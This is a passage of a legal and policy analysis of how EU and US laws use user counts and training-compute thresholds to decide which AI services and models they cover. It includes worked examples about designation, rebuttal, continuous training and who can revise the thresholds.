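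The main question was what kind of service ChatGPT is. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. A chatbot that answers only from what it learned in training wouldn't fit that definition. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that they argued in 2023 that ChatGPT would fit once it had access to the web. The Commission, and OpenAI in its transparency reports, had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties for search engines since 2024. According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Commission's announcement calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can answer questions by searching the web.

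Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that search users are only part of ChatGPT's audience. OpenAI's figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT only for tasks that involve no web search, such as editing a letter. The omission didn't affect the result, because search alone had about 3.5 times as many users as the threshold requires. But the distinction could matter for the duties that follow. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe them as applying to the search function, while the Commission says it can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems. How far the duties extend to conversations without a search is unsettled.

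For a smaller chatbot, which users are counted could decide whether the law's heavier duties apply. Suppose a company has 60 million monthly users in the EU, and its chatbot searches the web for 35 million of them. If the company records which conversations included a search, it can report 35 million and stay below the threshold. If it can't tell those users from the rest, the Commission could cite the Zalando ruling and count all 60 million. The company would also have to count people who didn't ask for a search if the chatbot ran one anyway.

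In OpenAI's earlier disclosures, ChatGPT's search users rose from 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, just under the 45 million threshold, to 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025. The Commission designated ChatGPT eleven months after that second period ended. A published count makes it easy to prove that a service is large enough, but regulators still have to decide how to classify a new kind of service.

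The Commission designated the discussion site Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox on the same day as ChatGPT. All three companies had themselves reported crossing the threshold, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*. Roblox estimated 46.6 million users, less than 4 percent above the threshold of 45 million. A small change in how it removed duplicate accounts could have put its count below the threshold. Unlike AI training compute, a user count can fall, and the Commission can withdraw a designation if a service stays below 45 million for a whole year.

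### How much carries over to the AI Act

No court has interpreted the AI Act's presumption, so the comparison that follows is an inference from the Act's wording. Article 52 uses much of the same language as the DMA.

| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the presumption | Turnover or market value, and user numbers | More than 10^25 operations of training compute |
| What the law presumes | Impact, gateway role and entrenched position | High-impact capabilities |
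| When the company argues its case | With its notification | With its notification |
| Standard in the law's text | "Sufficiently substantiated", "exceptionally" and "manifestly" | "Sufficiently substantiated" and "exceptionally" |
| What the company must achieve | Call the presumption into question | Demonstrate that the model presents no systemic risks |
| Next step if it succeeds | The Commission may accept the arguments or open a market investigation | The model leaves the top class |
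| Time for the Commission to decide | 45 working days | No deadline |

The General Court based its high standard on two words, "exceptionally" and "manifestly". Article 52 of the AI Act contains only the first, while the second comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. A provider could therefore argue that the AI Act's standard is lower. The Commission would have good grounds to reply that the Act demands more, because a gatekeeper only needs to raise a serious enough question to get an investigation, whereas an AI provider is asking for a final decision in its favour. A court seems unlikely to accept mere doubts. It would probably start from the ByteDance standard and might well raise it.

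AI providers may be able to use a wider range of evidence than companies contesting designation under the DMA. The DMA's preamble limits rebuttal to evidence that relates directly to its numerical criteria. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission should judge high-impact capabilities with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. A provider whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations but scores far below the leading models on a broad set of tests would have evidence similar to Microsoft's about Bing. If it submitted only one or two tests on which its model scores poorly and left out those on which it does well, its figures, like ByteDance's, would be accurate but wouldn't prove the point.

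The rule against new evidence is harder to apply to the AI Act. An AI provider that notifies before training can submit only forecast scores. If the Commission rejects its arguments and the finished model then performs poorly, the provider will want to show a court the real results. The General Court excluded ByteDance's late evidence partly because of the DMA's short timetable, which the AI Act lacks. It would also be odd to fault a provider for not submitting test results that didn't yet exist, given the court's limit on unrealistic demands. Even so, the provider would be wise to send new results to the Commission before it reaches a decision.

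Zalando's case is relevant when a provider can't separate the compute that counts toward the threshold from the compute that doesn't. Suppose a company's records show that one cluster performed 1.6 × 10^25 operations during a project. The company says 7 × 10^24 of these were for experiments that the Commission's guidelines let it exclude, leaving 9 × 10^24. If it kept no record of which jobs were experiments, the Commission could reason as it did with Zalando's visitors and count the whole 1.6 × 10^25, because the company chose how to run the cluster and only it could have labelled the jobs.

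That reasoning depends on a reliable total. Nobody disputed that 83 million people used Zalando's site, and the DSA requires platforms to publish user numbers every six months. The AI Act requires no comparable public report. If a provider has notified nothing and no one knows how much computing its clusters did, the Commission would first have to obtain a total from which to subtract.

The General Court allowed the Commission to designate Zalando on the assumption that all of its visitors counted. A fine under the AI Act, however, requires intent or negligence. Poor records might be evidence of negligence, but a court would probably want more than an assumption about the missing figures before upholding a fine.

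The fee cases raise a separate problem for the Commission, which put its rules for counting training compute in guidelines. Article 53 of the AI Act empowers it to adopt delegated acts on how to measure and calculate items in a provider's technical documentation, including training compute. Suppose a provider's total is 9.4 × 10^24 operations without private synthetic data and 1.03 × 10^25 with it. If the Commission relied on the guidelines' rule that such data counts to classify the model, the provider could argue that a rule with that effect had to be in a delegated act.

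A provider challenging the Commission's method for measuring compute would have a weaker case than Meta and TikTok did. The DSA required a delegated act for the fee method, while the AI Act only permits one for measuring compute, and the Zalando ruling suggests that a designation can stand without a common method. The Commission could also rely on the AI Act's preamble, under which synthetic data generation counts toward the total. The provider's argument would be stronger against a rule with no clear basis in the Act, such as the exclusion of published synthetic data, but that exclusion lowers the total, so a provider near the threshold would rarely want to challenge it.

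## How changes in training methods and costs affect who is covered

Even if a regulator establishes a model's training compute correctly, a fixed threshold can cover the wrong developers within a few years. As training costs fall, more ordinary models exceed the threshold, and better training methods let developers build leading models without reaching it. Developers also keep training models after release, so a correct compute total may be out of date within months.

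### More models above a fixed threshold

Training compute for the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI figures cited in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. At that rate, a developer whose largest run took 10^25 operations would reach 10^26 in about 17 months. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the progress since 2018 to longer training runs. Because runs can't keep lengthening indefinitely, it says growth could slow after 2027 unless developers compensate with more chips.

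Each operation is also getting cheaper. Heffernan cites an August 2026 Epoch AI estimate that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023. If rental prices follow the same trend, a run of 10^26 operations that now costs about $140 million will cost about $63 million in two years and $19 million in five. The $500 million revenue test would still exempt smaller companies from the heavier duties in California and New York. The EU has no revenue test, and reaching its threshold of 10^25 operations would cost about $2 million in five years.

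Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that may have. Its newest entries date from mid-2025. Only two of the 33 have a numerical estimate above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It inferred many of the others from benchmark scores. When it tested that method on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

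Forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^26 vary widely. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 by 2026, followed by rapid growth:

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | about 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads | about 80 | 528 |

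These totals include only notable models, and treat a model and its later versions as one. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, for example, count once.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI counted 33 such models in mid-2025, so the number would have to grow by 38 to 89 percent a year to reach that range.

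Nobody appears to have published a full count of models above 10^26 for late 2026, so any comparison with the forecasts is rough. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* said in July that "only a handful" of models exceeded that level. That suggests fewer than the median forecast, but the article doesn't list them.

On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave stronger evidence, saying that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that some took far fewer, and that McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute. The median forecast therefore looks too high, at least for Anthropic. Other developers may have trained more models above the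 threshold, but most keep their figures secret.

A threshold that stays at 10^26 FLOP would eventually cover many models that are not at the frontier. In Epoch AI's median scenario, 235 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, but only 11 models released that year use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Many of the rest would be older or much smaller than the leaders. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and a fixed threshold would eventually cover many times that number.

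### More capability from the same compute

DeepSeek-V3 used about an eleventh of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, but DeepSeek reported that its model did much better on coding, mathematics and multilingual tests. The comparison reflects better algorithms, better data and help from R1, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them. It does show that a model trained with eleven times as much compute isn't necessarily better.

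Anthropic's statement suggests that this is also true of leading closed models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification on social media that the total apparently includes reinforcement learning and other later training. A commenter there points out that the word "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10^26.

Under SB 53, Anthropic is a frontier developer if even one of its models exceeded the compute threshold. But the duties to publish a transparency report and report safety incidents apply only to frontier models. The law would therefore not require a transparency report for a Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, even if Anthropic were a frontier developer and the model were among the most capable in the world. The same model would be well above the EU's threshold.

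According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the training compute of the models involved, so outsiders can't check the claim. It would fit with California's decision to sue OpenAI under other laws, although the state may have had different reasons.

Reinforcement learning has also come to use a larger share of some developers' compute. DeepSeek used only about 0.2 percent of V3's chip-hours on the final stages of training, which included reinforcement learning. By July 2025, xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pre-training. The legal totals include these stages, so counting only pre-training now risks a much larger error. If reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, a developer that leaves it out reports half the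 true figure.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes recent OpenAI data on how well its models predict text before their later training. The results barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Pre-training results then improved sharply, starting with GPT-5.3. Predicting text isn't the same as training compute, so the flat period doesn't prove that OpenAI stopped using more. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little text on which to test the models.

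Distillation is harder to measure, and the EU total for a distilled model leaves out the training of the larger model it learned from. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, so even the European threshold may not cover models of that kind. OpenAI hasn't published enough about their training to show how much it relied on larger models.

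None of the thresholds count the computation a model performs when people use it. A model with 200 billion active parameters needs about 4 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. Writing 100,000 tokens of reasoning first takes about 100 times as many operations and may let the model solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong, but its training compute stays the same. Heffernan estimates that running models will take roughly two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026, although much of that comes from serving more customers rather than longer reasoning.

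### Is compute still a useful first filter?

Erben and colleagues accept that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, but still consider training compute the best measure available before release. McCandlish also says computing resources remain an important foundation for AI development.

Compute can remain important even as algorithms improve. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more as training runs get larger. In one of his invented examples, a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. If real improvements follow that pattern, a company with both good algorithms and a large budget will stay well ahead of one with good algorithms alone.

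OpenAI has proposed comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Perplexity reflects better algorithms but not later training. thezvi also notes that scores are hard to compare when models divide text into tokens differently. A regulator would also need a finished or partly trained model and a standard set of test texts. Perplexity could help officials decide which models to examine more closely, but a developer couldn't use it before training to determine whether a law will apply.

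The case against compute is strongest when a law uses it as the only test. A first filter can include some harmless models, because officials can examine and exempt them later. Missing a leading model is a more serious error, because no later step will catch it. Anthropic's statement suggests that a threshold of 10^26 now misses some. A threshold of 10^25 would miss fewer, but it would need a second test to avoid imposing heavy duties on models that are no longer close to the frontier. The EU has second tests in rebuttal and designation, but the American state laws have neither.

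Anthropic supported SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers, which would cover more of its own models. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently, though it can't see their figures.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Erben and colleagues favour the opposite change in Europe, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. Raising a threshold keeps the number of covered models manageable as compute gets cheaper, while lowering it keeps capable models covered as training gets more efficient, and no single number can do both indefinitely. For California, the lower number looks better because the revenue test already limits the heavier duties to large companies.

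### Crossing the threshold after release

Developers now update models so often that it can be hard to tell whether a new version is a new model. California's definition of a frontier model, quoted by the California Department of Technology, counts later training that a developer applies to a "preceding foundation model", so each version's compute total includes that of the version it came from.

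Suppose a company had $900 million in revenue in 2026 and has never trained a model above 10^26. In 2027 it releases a chatbot and keeps improving it:

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Total operations | Likely position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company releases the model | 9.2 × 10^25 | Not covered |
| 1 June | It releases an update after more reinforcement learning | 9.7 × 10^25 | Not covered |
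| 1 September | It starts a 60-day run that will add 6 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^25 | Large frontier developer |
| 1 October | The run is half finished | 10^26 | The model is about to pass the threshold |
| 31 October | The run ends | 1.03 × 10^26 | Frontier model |
| 15 November | The company releases the new version | 1.03 × 10^26 | Transparency report due |

The company probably becomes a large frontier developer on 1 September, when it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26. The definition expressly counts reinforcement learning applied to an earlier model, so a court would probably reject any argument that the company is only updating an old model.

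SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model, so the company's report is due by 15 November. The November version is better seen as a new model because it is the company's first frontier model, though the company might argue that the chatbot isn't new, since it has had the same name since March.

The June version stays at 9.7 × 10^25, even if customers keep using it. If it causes a serious incident in December, the company could argue that it doesn't have to report the incident because no frontier model was involved. An investigating official would therefore have to establish which version was running as well as how much compute the company had used. Because the EU treats later development as part of the same model, a similar update that passed 10^25 might bring older versions under the Act too, although the guidelines don't settle this.

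Continuous training makes the date less certain. If the company instead added 2 × 10^23 operations every day from 1 June, its total would reach 10^26 after 15 days. An error of 5 percent in the total would move that date by about 25 days. Because the company never planned a separate run, it would also be hard to say when it first intended to cross the threshold. The company could avoid much of this uncertainty by recording, for each saved version of the model, the version it came from, the operations added and the date.

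When a developer trains two models from the same base model, whether they meet a threshold can depend on whether their compute is counted separately or together. Suppose a company trains a base model with 9.2 × 10^25 operations, then uses another 5 × 10^24 to make a coding model and 6 × 10^24 to make a scientific one. The two models have totals of 9.7 × 10^25 and 9.8 × 10^25. California's definition seems to treat them separately, so neither would exceed its 10^26 threshold for a frontier model. If both counted as development of one model, the total would be 1.03 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. The EU has a broader idea of a single model and could combine the compute of models near its own threshold in this way, but the total would include training that each model did not receive. The case for counting both would be much stronger if the company later merged the two models.

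Another way to decide whether an update creates a new model is to look at how much its behaviour changes, rather than how much compute the update used. A study in the same European research collection as the one by Erben and colleagues takes this approach. The two tests could produce different results, because a short training run can change a model's behaviour considerably while a long one may change it little. The behavioural test is closer to what regulators care about, but a developer can't apply it until the update exists.

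### Who can change the thresholds

The European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold under Article 51(3) to keep up with technology. It must do so through a delegated act, which gives the European Parliament and the member states three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. The Act sets no formula for a new threshold and no date for reviewing the current one. Erben and colleagues recommend regular reviews. The threshold doesn't appear to have changed as of early December 2026.

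In its annual review, California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature. The department has to consider:

- thresholds in federal law and international standards
- the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can learn before training or release that the law will cover them
- whether the test is simple
- whether people outside the company can verify the result

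The aims of simplicity, early notice and outside verification conflict. A compute threshold meets the first two but is hard for outsiders to verify, while benchmark scores are easier for them to check but come later. The federal government's current definition of a covered frontier model is little help because it depends on classified tests.

The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic's statement. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's register of agency reports, showed no filing in August, and no report appears to have been published since. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the annual review as a way to keep the law from covering more and more developers as compute grows. In its first review, the department now also has to address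 leading models that fall below the threshold.

Governor Newsom's separate recommendations, released on 18 November, include independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. That figure could help identify companies whose methods are improving quickly, but it wouldn't measure a model's training compute. Neither article mentions a change to the 10^26 threshold.

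California legislators have twice considered letting officials adjust what an AI law covers. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update the bill's definition of a covered model by regulation every year, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust its coverage, but legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

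| Method | Who makes the final decision | Main check | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | European Commission | Parliament or member states can object | No change apparent |
| California annual review | Legislature and governor | Normal lawmaking | First report due by 1 January 2027 |
| Attorney General regulation in the earlier SB 53 | Attorney General | Public comment and court review | Removed before SB 53 passed |

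Using the removed power to change the thresholds by regulation would probably have been faster than the annual review. California normally requires at least 45 days of public comment on a proposed regulation, whereas a bill passed in 2027 would usually take effect on 1 January 2028. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be about five times larger by that date than when the department made its recommendation.

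### Giving developers notice

Changing a threshold quickly can disrupt developers' plans. Suppose a company starts a 90-day run of 4 × 10^25 operations on 1 November 2027, and California lowers its threshold to 10^25 on 1 January 2028. The company would become a frontier developer two-thirds of the way through a run it had planned under the old rule. Companies that finished such runs years earlier might also be covered, because the definition includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model.

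Developers also worry about giving one official too much discretion. The FRONTIER Act is a federal bill based largely on the California and New York laws, and in *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi describes an early objection that a regulator could move its thresholds. thezvi replies that no law can deal with catastrophic risks and also guarantee that it will never restrict an open model. That is a fair answer to a demand for permanent exemption, but the law still needs to limit how a regulator changes the thresholds.

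A threshold tied to the largest recent training run would adjust automatically. For example, if the threshold were a tenth of the largest run and that run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. But developers would have to know how much compute their competitors used to determine whether the law covered them, and one unusually large run could raise the threshold enough to exempt many capable models. A fixed schedule of future thresholds would be easier to follow, but legislators would have to predict how quickly compute and training efficiency will grow.

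A better arrangement would let the regulator change the threshold within a range set by the legislature, such as 10^25 to 10^27, after public comment and with published reasons. A lower threshold could apply only to training runs, including updates to existing models, that start at least six months after the decision. The company in the example could finish its run under the old rule, but a major update the following autumn would be covered. Raising the threshold needs less notice because it removes duties, though the regulator should first check that the change wouldn't exempt any of the most capable models.
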